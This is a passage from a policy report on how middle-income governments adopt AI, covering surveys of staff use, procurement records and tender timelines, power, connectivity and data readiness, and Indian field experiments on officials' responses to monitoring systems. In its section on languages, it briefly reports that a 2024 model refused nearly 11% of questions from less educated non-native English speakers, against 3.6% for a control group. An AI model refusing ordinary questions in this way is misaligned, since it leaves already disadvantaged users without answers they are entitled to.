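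Much of this use must be shadow AI, because so few governments have issued licences or rules. The amount cannot be estimated from the gap between the surveys, because they covered different countries and asked different questions. Gillespie and colleagues (2025) asked about shadow AI more directly, in a survey of more than 32,000 employees in 47 countries, in private firms as well as government. Nearly 70% preferred free public AI tools to those their employers provided, and almost half had uploaded sensitive information from their organisation to public platforms. In a tax office or a police force, that information could include citizens' tax records or criminal histories, with no log of who uploaded what.

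As with judges, official licences reduce shadow AI only if the approved tool is as convenient as the free one. Warning screens do little, because people get used to dismissing them. The World Bank suggests that governments without approved tools study how their staff already use unofficial ones, to learn which features staff need. It also describes how BBVA, a large private bank, gave its first licences to the most motivated employees and took them back from anyone who didn't use them. The number of users grew from 3,000 to 11,000 in about a year. A ministry could copy this, though civil service rules might prevent it from giving useful software to only some staff, or unions might object.

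Training records are another way to count officials, and India has a particularly large set. iGOT Karmayogi, its online learning platform for civil servants, has more than 15 million registered users, of whom more than 1.3 million, or about 9%, have completed a course related to AI. Completed courses count towards officials' annual appraisals, so some will have clicked through the material for the credit. The figure is still a useful rough measure of how many Indian officials have had any formal introduction to AI, and it is far below the share who would probably say they use it.

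These surveys suggest a rough starting point for a forecast. In a typical middle-income government in 2026, a large minority of office staff, and perhaps a majority, probably have access to generative AI, mostly through personal accounts. Enterprise licences are much rarer, and routine use of an official tool is rarer still. The first estimate rests mainly on surveys of people who chose to respond, and the others on fewer than 30 governments, so a better survey could move any of them by 20 percentage points.

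### Launches that took weeks or months

A few middle-income governments have introduced AI much faster than the surveys suggest. Malaysia arranged access to Google's Gemini assistant for about 445,000 public officials. A government can bring hundreds of thousands of people to the access stage in one deal, whereas an identity scheme has to enrol them one by one.

The Malaysian number measures access. Routine use is probably lower, perhaps partly because of limited training. Malaysian civil servants have consistently asked for more advanced digital and data training than they received, and their interest in generative AI was particularly strong. A bulk licence also risks vendor lock-in once officials have built their templates and habits around one product.

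In early 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, many of China's local governments announced that they had installed DeepSeek's models in their own systems. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the trained numbers that determine how a model responds, so a city can run one on its own servers without buying a licence for each official. The OECD notes that governments may prefer such models because they can keep control of their data and depend less on one supplier. Chinese cities also had an incentive to announce early, since officials tend to benefit from being seen to follow a national priority. Some of the installations were probably little more than a chat window on an internal network.

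Other middle-income governments could in principle do the same, since any of them can download DeepSeek's weights, but few have as many engineers and servers in their city halls. Some governments have restricted DeepSeek's products on security grounds, which would rule out its models for them but leave other open-weight models available.

India's Kisan e-Mitra chatbot answers farmers' questions about PM-KISAN, a national scheme that pays them a small income. It handled 2.7 million queries in 186 days, or about 14,500 a day. The scheme has more than 90 million beneficiaries, so this large total amounts to at most three queries for every hundred farmers over six months, though most farmers may have had nothing to ask. The query count doesn't show how many users the chatbot saved from visiting an office, which would be a better test of it.

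Brazil's federal government took a narrower approach, giving AI coding tools to its digital teams, which used them to speed up work on 53 projects. Software teams are a natural place to start because they can judge the output themselves and need little training, and their experience can later help other departments. But they are a small part of any civil service, and AI use could become routine among them years before it does in any benefits office.

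Each of these launches avoided a usual cause of delay. Malaysia bought for everyone at once, Chinese cities could skip the purchase, Kisan e-Mitra did not require officials to change their work, and Brazil started with the staff who needed the least help. These launches show that a middle-income state can reach the access stage within months once it decides to. Agencies that need an AI system to read their own case files cannot use most of these shortcuts and have to wait for a tender.

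## Procurement records and the way governments buy AI

An agency that buys through a tender usually has to publish a notice of what it wants, and often another naming the winner. These notices are good evidence of the contract stage of adoption, and unlike survey answers, they do not depend on what one official knows about the rest of the government. They are available for about 150 countries, far more than answered the World Bank's survey. But an agency can also get AI without a tender, and then it may publish nothing.

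### Six million contracts

The World Bank's *AI Procurement Contracts* (2026) draws on 6,127,564 contracts from three sources: the Bank's own notices, the European Union's online tender journal, and the Open Contracting Partnership, a non-profit that helps governments publish their contracts. Language models classified the contracts by their descriptions and identified 17,865 that concerned AI in countries with a known income group, or about three in every thousand.

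The World Bank report charts 15,760 of these contracts, sorted by whether the AI serves the front end or back end of government. The shares in the last column are calculated from the counts.

| Income group | Front-end contracts | Back-end contracts | Back-end share |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,443 | 11,156 | 88.5% |
| Upper-middle | 146 | 1,190 | 89.1% |
| Lower-middle | 149 | 1,302 | 89.7% |
| Low | 36 | 338 | 90.4% |
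| All | 1,774 | 13,986 | 88.7% |

Governments at every income level therefore buy AI mainly for internal functions. Across all groups, 78.5% of the systems used predictive or optimisation models. (Optimisation models look for the best way to do something, such as plan patrol routes or allocate hospital beds.) Only 7.6% used generative AI, mostly in the front end. The contract descriptions for the other 14% were presumably unclear about the type of AI. Even if all of those systems were generative, the total generative share would be under 22%.

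These percentages mainly describe rich countries, which signed 80% of the contracts in the table. Middle-income countries signed 2,787, or 18%. If 7.6% of those were for generative AI, the group would have about 210 such contracts on record, fewer than three per country.

The method probably introduced some errors. The World Bank report and the data catalogue name GPT-5, an OpenAI model, as the classifier. Nayyar and colleagues, who documented the data, instead say that DeepSeek and Gemini identified the AI contracts, and they do not guarantee that a second run would give identical results. The error rate matters more than the choice of model. Because AI contracts are so rare, a classifier that wrongly flagged one ordinary contract in a thousand would add about 6,100 false ones, a third of the total. It would also miss any AI not mentioned in a contract's description, such as an assistant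 included in a renewal of office software.

The number of contracts per country also suggests that many are missing. High-income countries average 279 back-end contracts, while both middle-income groups average 27 or 28. Rich governments do buy more AI, but the gap among tax authorities was less than twofold, and this one is tenfold. Many middle-income governments publish only some of their tenders. Those that borrow from the World Bank may appear in the data mostly through projects it finances, which would over-represent the systems lenders like to pay for, such as flood warnings and crop monitoring.

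The contracts probably also span several years, including some before ChatGPT, so the generative share of current purchases is likely to be higher than 7.6%. Spending has risen quickly where figures exist. According to Open Contracting Partnership's *The surprising shifts in how the public sector is buying AI* (2025), British government contracts for AI projects had reached £573 million by August 2025, more than in the whole of 2024.

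Procurement data are best read as a minimum estimate of how much AI governments have. They show that middle-income governments have taken predictive AI through a full tender many times, which is encouraging for the contract stage. They are weak evidence that governments have little generative AI, because the most common generative tools are the least likely to need a tender.

### From a need to a working system

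Consider again the hypothetical tax authority that wants software to summarise taxpayers' objections and draft replies. An ordinary purchase would have seven steps:

1. **Need.** The objections department makes a case for the software, and senior managers approve it.
2. **Budget line.** The finance ministry sets money aside, usually for one financial year.
3. **Specification.** The authority writes down what the software must do and how it will score the bids.
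4. **Tender.** It publishes the notice, answers questions from suppliers, waits for the deadline and scores the bids.
5. **Appeal.** It announces the intended winner, and losing bidders have a fixed period in which to complain.
6. **Award.** The authority and the winner sign the contract.
7. **Acceptance.** The supplier installs the software, and the authority tests it before paying in full.

Procurement laws limit how long some of the middle steps can take. Under Kenya's procurement act of 2015, an agency has at most 30 days to evaluate bids and must then wait at least 14 days before signing. A losing bidder can use those 14 days to complain to a review board, which has 21 days to decide. Either side then has 14 days to go to the High Court, which has 45 days to decide, and another seven to go to the Court of Appeal, which also has 45. If every step takes the maximum time, a rival can hold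 up a contract for 146 days, nearly five months. If a court misses its deadline, the board's decision stands.

In the Philippines, the procurement law of 2003 allowed three months between the opening of bids and the award. A 2024 law cut this to 60 days.

These are legal limits, not measured durations, and agencies can miss them or cancel a tender and start again. Actual durations would be better evidence, and analysts could calculate them from the dates on published notices, but the World Bank's charts show the number of contracts, not how long they took. The limits also don't cover the first three steps or the last one. The available measurements suggest that whole programmes take much longer. Indian courts had spent only 35% of their current digitisation budget two and a half years after the cabinet approved it, and treasury systems financed by the World Bank took at least six or seven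 years.

The slowest parts of a purchase are probably those for which procurement law sets no time limit. An authority that misses the deadline for one year's budget has to wait for the next, and writing a specification for an unfamiliar product could easily take several months. A reasonable guess is that a modest AI system will take one to two years to go from identified need to signed contract if there is no serious dispute, but no measurements of AI purchases in middle-income countries directly support this estimate. A failed tender would add most of another year.

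### Why AI is awkward to buy

Suppliers often charge for AI by use, but a budget line is a fixed sum. If every farmer in India's PM-KISAN scheme asked the Kisan e-Mitra chatbot one question a month, it would receive about three million a day, some 200 times the number it has handled. An official budgeting for such a service could greatly overestimate or underestimate its cost, and a successful launch could use up the year's money in weeks. Governments also buy electricity and phone calls by the unit, but they can predict those bills from decades of earlier ones.

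The unit price is also uncertain. The World Bank notes that fees for language models have been falling, but that suppliers are selling below cost to win customers, so the fall may not last. A licence with a fixed price per official makes the bill predictable, but the agency also pays for officials who never open the tool.

Fixed specifications can also go out of date before an agency signs a contract. Bidders need to compete on the same terms, so an agency normally has to describe what it wants before it sees any offers and cannot change the description much afterwards. Developers of leading models release new ones every few months and withdraw old ones. If the tax authority specified a model in 2027 and signed in 2029, the supplier might no longer offer it. In many legal systems, switching to a newer model could count as a change to the contract, and a losing bidder might argue that the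 authority should have held a new tender.

The authority could specify results instead of naming a model. For example, it might require the software to summarise 500 past objections with no more than a certain number of serious errors. The supplier could use any model that passed, and could later replace it with a better one that passed the same test. But experienced staff would have to take time from their normal work to choose the 500 cases, write correct summaries and judge the answers.

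In the World Bank's survey, 80% of low- and lower-middle-income governments had no way of evaluating AI performance or only basic monitoring. That is about 19 of 24 respondents, so the figure is rough. Without its own tests, an agency has to rely on suppliers' claims when it scores bids, and it cannot be sure at acceptance that it has received what it paid for.

Annual budgets are also built around purchases whose largest cost comes first, such as a bridge or a fleet of vans. With AI, most of the cost comes after launch, in usage fees, monitoring, security fixes and updates for changes in the law. The World Bank describes a common cycle in which governments fund the launch generously and underfund operation until the system needs an expensive replacement. This affects the later stages of adoption, because officials will not keep using a tool routinely if it gets worse and nobody has the money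 to fix it.

### Ways round the tender

An agency can skip several of the seven steps. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024) is based on interviews with employees of seven American cities, five of which could not build AI themselves. Full solicitations followed every step in order, but some cities joined a contract that another public body had already negotiated (a piggyback contract) or bought a tool that cost less than the threshold for a tender. Middle-income governments have similar shortcuts, including framework agreements, in which a central body chooses suppliers and sets terms once and agencies then place orders.

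AI often enters an agency fastest through software the agency already has. A supplier adds an assistant to its office or cloud package, and officials get it with the next update or for an extra fee. The Open Contracting Partnership, which spoke to more than 50 practitioners and experts, mainly in the United States and Europe, found that governments were mostly buying ready-made licences for uses such as writing help and document management. It also found that central agencies were increasingly negotiating for whole governments. The World Bank's contracts include many custom-built predictive systems. The two findings are compatible if custom systems need their own tenders, while assistants often come under contracts for something else.

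Agencies get some AI without buying it, through free pilots, grants, university partnerships and donor-funded packages. These routes are attractive to ministries with small technology budgets. A donor can pay for a system before the ministry has a budget line, and a free pilot needs no specification. This saves a year or more and lets staff find out whether the tool is useful before the ministry commits any money.

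Saving time this way leads to vendor lock-in. Suppose the tax authority's pilot is free, and 40 officials each correct five draft replies a day for six months. By the end, the supplier's system holds about 25,000 corrected replies, along with the authority's templates and links to its case database. If the authority then holds a tender, a rival with an equally good model starts without any of these, so its drafts do worse in the test and its bid has to include the cost of rebuilding the links. The first supplier will probably win even though the tender is fair on paper, and it will set its price knowing this.

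According to the World Bank, suppliers reinforce this effect with free pilots, exclusive contracts and bundled features. It recommends applying procurement rules to the pilot as well as the contract that follows. That could mean a one-page agreement that the logs, corrections and settings belong to the government, and that the supplier will hand them over in a format others can use. A ministry that signed this on the first day would keep most of the speed of a free pilot.

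How much lock-in matters depends on how an agency uses AI. If officials use an assistant only to edit letters, changing supplier means learning a new interface, and a small ministry may reasonably accept that in exchange for a simple purchase. The World Bank says agencies must be able to switch suppliers for identity checks, decisions on benefit eligibility and security systems, where a failure does far more harm. A government that depends on one supplier may also be slow to get better models from others, so a purchasing shortcut that speeds up access can delay the later stages.

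These routes also make it harder to date adoption. After a long pilot or a bundled upgrade, hundreds of officials may use a tool every week before any contract for it exists. Contract records would then date adoption several years too late, and a sudden increase in contracts might mean only that governments had begun paying for tools they already used.

### One project in six

Signing a contract does not guarantee a working system. The World Bank warns that when a system is too complex for an agency's capacity, one information technology (IT) project in six ends with a cost overrun of about 200%. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) is the source of the figure and compared the budgets and results of 1,471 projects. The average cost overrun was 27%, but one project in six was a "black swan", with an average cost overrun of 200% and a schedule overrun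 of almost 70%.

The original article does not link these overruns to weak capacity. In its sample, 92% of the projects belonged to public agencies, 83% were in the United States, and the average cost was $167 million. Flyvbjerg and Budzier found little difference between these projects and the private and European ones in the sample, but they did not report results for middle-income countries. Agencies with fewer specialists might well have more black swans, but the study cannot show that.

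The averages also imply that most projects were close to budget. If a sixth of the projects exceeded their budgets by 200%, they would have added 33 percentage points to the average. Since the average was 27%, the other five-sixths must have come in an average of about 8% under budget. In *Overspend?*, Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2013) found a similar pattern in public-sector IT, where the typical project had no cost overrun but took 24% longer than expected.

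A larger study, *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022), supports this picture. It covers 5,392 projects completed between 2002 and 2014. Cost overruns followed a power law, in which most values are small but extreme ones are far more common than in a normal distribution. Delays followed the same pattern in the subset of projects with data on them. Flyvbjerg and colleagues propose that this happens because the parts of an IT system depend on each other, so a fault in one can force changes in many others. A computer simulation of this process produced the same kind of distribution, which shows that the explanation could work but not that it is the right one.

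A typical delay and a small chance of a very long one are more useful for forecasting than an average. An agency that plans a two-year project should expect it to take about two and a half years, with perhaps a one-in-six chance of it taking almost three and a half or more. These estimates are somewhat optimistic, because a sample of completed projects leaves out those that governments abandoned.

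The risk also differs by type of project. Budzier and Flyvbjerg counted a project as an outlier if it exceeded its budget by more than 25%, and 18% of public-sector projects did so. The share was 41% for data management projects and 24% for those using standard software. The high share for data management is a concern for back-end AI, which often depends on cleaning and joining old records. Ready-made products aren't necessarily safe either, perhaps because agencies underestimate the work of fitting them to their own rules. A drafting assistant with no connection to the case database should be much less risky, since it has few parts that can affect each other.

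### Faster ways to buy

In Rwanda, a low-income country, agencies using the Public Procurement for Innovation framework now describe a public problem in the specification and let firms propose the technology. Kamanzi explains in *World Bank Says Rwanda Can Use Government Spending to Build Local AI* that the firms compete in stages and keep the intellectual property in what they develop. This suits AI well because the agency does not have to predict which model will be best, and it can drop a weak proposal after the first stage instead of after a full contract.

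The World Bank recommends Rwanda's approach but does not report how many contracts it has produced, how long they took or whether the systems are still running. A staged competition could take longer than a single tender. Its main advantage may be avoiding tenders that collapse because the specification was wrong.

Governments can also do the slow parts of procurement once for many buyers. According to the Open Contracting Partnership, the US state of Georgia asked firms to show that they were qualified to do AI work and now has a list of 19 suppliers, many of them small, that its agencies can hire. A central list or framework removes most of the tender for every agency after the first, which makes it particularly useful in countries with many small municipalities. But one bad choice at the centre can affect every buyer that uses the list or framework.

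Several countries could also buy together. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, has combined the demand of low- and middle-income countries and greatly improved their access to vaccines. Estonia, Finland and Iceland jointly own and operate X-Road, a system through which public bodies exchange data. But AI for a tax office is harder to share than a vaccine because it has to follow national tax law, work in national languages and connect to national databases. A joint purchase might also start slowly, because several governments would have to agree on the terms. Countries could more easily agree on common requirements, such as the right to export their data, and then buy separately.

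The best evidence is for smaller projects, though none of it is experimental. Budzier and Flyvbjerg found that each extra year of a project's duration added 4.2 percentage points to its average cost risk. This may be partly because difficult projects take longer, so splitting one in two would not necessarily remove the risk. Flyvbjerg and Budzier also describe how Emirates NBD, a bank in Dubai, replaced its core software during a merger that doubled the project's size. The bank divided the work into modules, refused to add new features, and finished only 7% late and 18% over budget. But this is one well-run bank, and they chose it because it succeeded.

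Singapore's SEA-LION programme, which develops language models for Southeast Asia, set out to train models from scratch but switched to adapting existing ones when better open models appeared. The World Bank attributes this flexibility to modest early investment. A government that had signed a large contract to build a model might have had to finish it.

The World Bank also suggests contracts that make switching suppliers possible later by letting the government export its data, requiring standard connections between the model and other software, limiting price rises and leaving the government free to hold a new tender. Biometric Update's *World Bank unveils DPI procurement guide for more integrated digital services* (2026) describes the Bank's recent guide to buying digital public infrastructure, which tells governments to hire an independent body to check the work and to require a handover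 plan from the supplier. Such terms are probably easier to get before a system is in daily use, when the supplier still has to win the business.

Smaller contracts need more staff to manage them. The World Bank prefers a small permanent team that owns the system throughout its life, hires suppliers for limited tasks and improves the software as officials use it. Some practitioners believe that governments could get 85% of the functions they need for 10% of the usual cost this way. Their estimate is based on experience rather than measurement, and it assumes a team that many middle-income agencies do not have.

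The Tony Blair Institute's *Delivering AI Impact* (2026) also argues that governments need stronger technical and procurement skills, and warns them against running many pilots with no route to wider use. The institute has an interest in governments adopting AI, because it advises them on technology and a major donor is Larry Ellison, a founder of the software company Oracle. The warning is still sound, because a pilot without a budget line can end as soon as the free period does. An agency can reduce that risk by asking for next year's money when the pilot starts, but it would then have to make its case to the finance ministry before it had any results.

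## Measurements of electricity, connectivity, data and computing capacity

After signing a contract for an AI system, an agency still needs electricity, an internet connection, access to a computer that can run the model, and records for it to use. A shortage of any of these is a binding constraint if easing it would lead to earlier adoption. Electricity and internet access are often binding constraints in low-income countries. Most national agencies in middle-income countries probably have enough of both and are delayed more by the state of their records.

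### Power, connections and phones

The table's figures for internet use and data centres come from the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025), and the rest come from the World Bank's 2026 report.

| Measure | Low income | Middle income | High income |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with electricity, 2023 | under half | nearly all | nearly all |
| People using the internet | 27% | 54% (lower-middle) | 93% |
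| Internet speed, megabits per second | under 25 | under 25 (lower-middle) | over 300 |
| Adults with a mobile phone, 2024 | 63% | 95% (upper-middle) | 95% |
| Share of world data-centre capacity, June 2025 | under 0.1% | 5% (lower-middle), 18% (upper-middle) | 77% |

The last row covers co-location centres, which rent space to many customers. It leaves out the centres that large cloud companies build for themselves.

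Electricity reaches nearly everyone in middle-income countries, but the supply can be unreliable. About half of firms in South Asia and in Latin America and the Caribbean report power cuts, as do about three-quarters in sub-Saharan Africa. These shares do not distinguish firms that lose power for ten minutes a month from firms that lose it for six hours a day. During a power cut, an official with a charged laptop and a mobile connection can keep using an AI assistant hosted abroad, but a server in the ministry stops unless the ministry has a generator.

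Slow connections matter little for text. At 25 megabits per second, a typed question and its answer take a fraction of a second to send, and a scanned case file of 50 megabytes takes about 16 seconds. If a hundred officials sharing that line each uploaded a file at the same time, the last upload would finish after nearly half an hour, or later if uploads were slower than downloads. The delay is a nuisance, but an office can fix it by paying for a faster line.

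Prices are a bigger problem for citizens than for agencies. In low-income countries, a basic fixed broadband subscription costs 29% of average monthly income, about 30 times the share in high-income countries. A typical smartphone costs about 60% of monthly income, compared with 4% in high-income countries. Women in low- and middle-income countries are 13% less likely than men to own a smartphone. A welfare agency that moved its enquiries to a chat assistant would therefore reach men more easily than women, unless it also kept a telephone line or an in-person counter.

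National averages also don't show whether networks reach the places where public offices are. The *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, notes that networks often do not extend much beyond densely populated areas. District welfare offices and village clinics may therefore lack the coverage that finance ministries and supreme courts have in large cities. Satellites can fill some of these gaps, and Bangladesh, Brazil and Nigeria have opened their markets to providers such as Starlink.

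China and India are evidence that a country can be strong in AI with mediocre connectivity. On UNCTAD's 170-country index of readiness for new technologies, China ranks 101st and India 99th for information and communications technology. They rank 21st and 36th overall because they come first and third for research. Both countries are very large, though, and a small country with the same connectivity would have far fewer engineers.

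### Two routes into an office

A chat assistant runs in its supplier's data centre, so the office needs only power, devices and a connection. UNCTAD lists data centres among the needs of countries that develop AI, not of those that adopt it. Usage figures support this, since middle-income countries had 23% of data-centre capacity in June 2025 but produced more than 40% of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025. In the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), the Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, said that developing economies "do not need large models or big data centers to reap [AI's] benefits."

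Paying the supplier can still be difficult. The World Bank reports that firms in some countries struggle to get foreign currency, or a payment card that a foreign AI company will accept. A ministry has better access to dollars than a small firm, but a subscription priced in dollars costs it more whenever the local currency falls.

A system that works on case records needs much more. The hypothetical tax authority might want software to check a taxpayer's objection against the facts. Tax returns are in one database, payments are in the treasury's, property is in the land registry's, and older objections are on paper. If the land registry lists owners by name and village, without tax numbers, the software could match a house to the wrong person with the same name, which could lead to a wrong tax bill.

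Linking agencies' databases requires shared identifiers, standard connections between systems, a catalogue that explains what each field means, and permission to share the data. Agencies that negotiate each exchange separately make slow progress, so some governments set common rules. India's consent system gives people a standard way to grant and withdraw permission for particular uses of their data. In Saudi Arabia, a high-income country, one platform connects data from more than 60 agencies.

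Many agencies have a management information system but use it for only some of their work. In Latin America and the Caribbean, two-thirds of the experts in one survey said government systems were only partly digitised. The records missing from these systems are rarely a random sample. If clerks enter simple claims in the database and keep difficult ones in folders, a model trained on the database will learn mostly from simple claims. It could look accurate in testing and then fail on the people who most need a careful decision.

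### Turning a paper archive into data

An agency that wants to use its paper files has to take several steps:

1. **Scan.** Staff find the files, put them in order and photograph every page.
2. **Read.** Software turns each image into text and works out which entry belongs in which row and column.
3. **Standardise.** Someone maps different labels for the same thing, such as "spouse" and "wife", to one category.
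4. **Link.** The agency matches each record to a person, firm or piece of land, ideally by an identity number.
5. **Check.** Staff compare a sample with the original pages and correct what the software got wrong.
6. **Switch.** New cases go straight into the database, or the archive starts going out of date at once.

AI has made reading and standardising records much cheaper. *Can LLMs Credibly Transform the Creation of Panel Data* (Bäcker-Peral, Meursault and Severen, 2025) tested this on printed tables of vehicle registrations that American states published in the early twentieth century. Layouts and labels differed by state, much as forms differ between district offices. The study built a checked set of 364 tables containing 50,653 numbers, using 79 tables to improve the instructions to the models and 285 for the test.

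The method cost $0.11 per page, compared with $6.14 to $8.24 for professional digitisation services. At those prices, digitising an archive of ten million pages would cost about $1.1 million instead of at least $61 million. Structural errors made 0.35% of the method's tables (one of 285) unusable, compared with 61.4% for Amazon Textract, a commercial program that reads documents.

These two results have different baselines, which is easy to miss in the World Bank's one-sentence summary of the study. The study compares cost with that of outsourcing to a service, and the 61.4% is the failure rate of older software, not of people who type up tables.

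The accuracy would be good enough for statistics but risky for deciding individual cases. The method got 95.4% of the numbers exactly right, 3.3% wrong and missed 1.4%. Half of the wrong numbers were within 5.5% of the true value. If a pension form has 20 fields and errors fall independently, a 3.3% error rate means that about half of all forms contain at least one wrong entry. Errors tend to cluster on bad pages, so the real share would be lower, but an agency would still have to check any entry that affects a payment.

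In the study, the model assigned numbers to the wrong counties when it read a warped scan of a table for Texas, although an earlier version of the method with older models had got them right. Such a mistake would be particularly serious in a land registry. An agency that upgrades its model should therefore repeat its checks, even if the new model is better on average.

The savings for a middle-income government would probably be less than 50-fold. The $0.11 figure leaves out scanning, the checked sample and the time spent on instructions, and a government's own clerks may cost less than the services in the comparison. Handwriting is a bigger uncertainty, because the study covered only print and many old welfare and land files are handwritten.

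Other studies of historical documents also find that current models read print well. *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) cites first evidence, from German patents of 1877–1918, that a model can make fewer errors than research assistants. In *The American Medical Directory Panel* (2026), Dahl, Li and colleagues extracted records from old directories of doctors in two ways. Rules written by AI coding agents recovered about 97% of the records that people had transcribed, more than a model that read the page images, and combining the two methods recovered about 98%. An agency could similarly run two methods and send a clerk only the records on which they disagree. Some errors would get through, because the two methods in that study sometimes failed on the same records.

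### Languages and public information

AI models give better answers about some governments than about others. For its 2026 report, the World Bank asked four leading models about 20 public services, from taxation to public safety, in each of 166 countries. It also had AI agents try to navigate government websites. Countries whose main official language is English scored 0.2 to 0.4 points higher in the chat test than others with similar income and government readiness, a modest advantage on a chart of scores that runs from 6 to 10. Spanish-speaking Ecuador also scored well for its income.

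The test compares countries, so it provides little evidence about users who write in different languages. Nigeria counts as English-speaking, but many Nigerians would prefer to ask in Hausa or Yoruba. How people write may matter too. According to MIT News, researchers found that accuracy fell most for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers of English. Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, refused nearly 11% of those users' questions, compared with 3.6% for a control group. The gap may be smaller in newer models.

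A model can be too unreliable for official advice even where the score is high. The United Kingdom did better in the World Bank's test than its income predicts. But Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reported that the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, tested popular models with more than 22,000 prompts and found their answers about British public services unreliable. A ministry that wants accurate answers will probably have to connect the model to its official pages and test it on real questions.

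The World Bank found that a country's score on the UN's e-government index predicted its chat results well but was a much poorer predictor of how well agents used its websites. Agents' performance depended more on how each site was built. Ministries can fix many of the sites' problems cheaply by publishing rules as text instead of scanned images, keeping links stable and ensuring that security settings do not block legitimate AI tools.

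Speech is harder for AI models because they need recordings to learn from. English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, according to the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, while most African languages have fewer than ten hours of usable audio with a clear licence. In Malawi, a low-income country, a public data trust used 15 agreements with media houses and government agencies to increase the high-quality audio in Chichewa from about 35 hours to more than 10,000, at a preliminary cost of under $10 an hour. A middle-income government with a national broadcaster could do the same for less than many pilot projects cost, although the recordings would still need transcripts for some uses.

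### When data must stay in the country

Some governments require public bodies to keep their data in the country. A 2019 Indonesian regulation does so unless the necessary technology is unavailable there, and Nigeria also requires local hosting of government data. Such rules can prevent an official from pasting a tax file into an AI assistant that runs abroad, but the official can still use the assistant for a speech or a public report. Many data protection laws follow the European Union's model, which also restricts agencies from reusing data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for, wherever the server is.

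Local storage protects data from some risks but exposes it to others. The World Bank notes that Ukraine moved core government data to foreign cloud providers in the first days of the 2022 invasion, as Russian strikes disrupted its data centres and power supply. Until about a week earlier, Ukrainian law had barred government bodies from using the public cloud. A less drastic option is a data embassy, a site abroad where a country stores its data under its own law. Estonia has one in Luxembourg, and several small states have copied the idea, but it requires trust between the two governments.

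Foreign cloud companies can also build data centres inside the country. Malaysia and Thailand have attracted them with clearer regulation, and India has given data centres infrastructure status, which makes them easier to finance. Local data centres can satisfy a rule that data be stored in the country without giving the government full control of the data. A 2018 American law, for example, lets US authorities demand data from an American company even if the server is abroad.

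An open-weight model like those the Chinese cities installed avoids the problem, because no data leaves the building. The cost per official depends heavily on how many officials share the server. Suppose a server with eight high-end AI chips costs $300,000, lasts five years and draws ten kilowatts around the clock, at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. It would cost about $69,000 a year, including less than $9,000 for electricity. If one server is enough for 5,000 officials, that is $14 per official per year, but for an agency of 100 people it is $690. If officials work 40 hours a week, the server would also be idle about three-quarters of the time, whereas a cloud customer who pays by use pays nothing overnight.

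These figures exclude the cost of a spare server and of the engineers who keep the system running. Many agencies would find it harder to hire engineers than to buy chips. A shared national service would spread both costs over many agencies. Open-weight models have generally trailed the best closed ones, and an agency that installs one may not replace it for years. Strict data rules are therefore more likely to keep frontier AI out of case files than to prevent agencies from using AI at all.

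### The constraints AI is loosening

AI is easing the shortage of machine-readable records. It can read old print for cents per page, and coding agents can write much of the software that connects databases. Models can also translate forms and explain rules in widely used languages without a separate project for each language. Where internet connections are poor, small models that run on a phone can do some jobs offline, such as identifying a crop disease from a photograph.

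AI does little to improve the electricity supply or extend the network to rural offices, and large data centres can raise electricity prices for everyone else. A model also cannot recover a date of birth that no clerk wrote down, or give the land registry a legal right to share its files. Some agencies that could share data do not want to, perhaps because a link would expose their errors or reduce their control.

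Treasury systems have taken six or seven years, so a welfare agency that started a similar project in 2027 might have usable records in 2033 or 2034. If AI cut a year or two from that, the records might be ready in about 2032. That saving is a guess, and an agency whose files are mostly printed could save more time. An agency that already has clean records and shared identifiers could skip most of this wait, which is a good reason to expect tax authorities to connect AI to their files years before welfare offices do.

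## Field experiments on how officials respond to new systems

An agency with a contract, a connection and clean records still depends on its staff to use the system. Field experiments give better evidence of what officials do than the World Bank's survey, in which digital agencies ranked resistance among the smaller obstacles to AI. In these experiments, a lottery decides which offices get a new system first, so later differences between those offices and the rest are probably due to the system.

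Five such experiments took place in India. None of them involved AI, but each introduced a system that some officials had reason to dislike.

| Place | New system | Size | Early result | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Udaipur, 2006–07 | Time stamps for nurses, tied to pay | 100 health centres | 59% of nurses present, against 30% | No effect after 16 months |
| Karnataka, 2011–12 | Fingerprint attendance records | 322 health centres | Attendance up 15% | Pilot wound down |
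| Bihar, 2012–13 | Wage money released only against a list of workers | 195 blocks, 33 million people | Spending down 24% | Stopped after seven months, then national from 2015 |
| Andhra Pradesh, 2010–12 | Biometric payment cards | 157 sub-districts, 19 million people | Leakage down 41% | Nearly cancelled in 2013, then kept |
| Jharkhand, 2016–17 | Fingerprint checks for food rations | 132 sub-districts, 15 million people | No fall in leakage at first | A stricter second stage, soon abandoned |

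Leakage is money or goods that a government pays out but the intended recipients never get.

### Absences that became exemptions

Village health centres in Udaipur, a district of Rajasthan, were closed 56% of the time in 2002–03, usually because the nurse was absent. Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster (2008), in *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse*, tested a remedy with the district administration and Seva Mandir, a local non-governmental organisation. Nurses in 49 of the 100 centres had to stamp a register three times on each monitored day, using a tamper-resistant machine. A nurse who missed more than half of the monitored days in a month lost pay for each absence, and faced suspension if she did so again the next month.

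The system worked well for about six months. In centres with one nurse, 59% of monitored nurses were at work on monitored days during unannounced visits between May and October 2006, compared with 30% of unmonitored nurses. From November to the following June, the figure was 43% in both groups.

The official records show how the effect disappeared. Nurses came less often, but the number of recorded absences did not rise. Instead, they reported more broken machines and more "exempt days", when they were supposedly doing surveys or immunisation work in the villages. Some machines looked as if someone had thrown them at a wall. Supervisors had to approve exempt days, so they must have either invented the excuses or accepted them.

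Banerjee and his co-authors think the supervisors granted generous exemptions to avoid conflict with both the head of the district and the nurses. The district head had proposed the penalties, so health officials could hardly refuse them, but they also had to face the angry nurses. With the exemptions, the rules stayed in place and everyone was formally following them, so the district head had no grounds for punishing anyone.

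Patients did not object either. The number of people visiting the centres did not rise even when more nurses were at work, perhaps because patients had long since turned to private healers and doctors.

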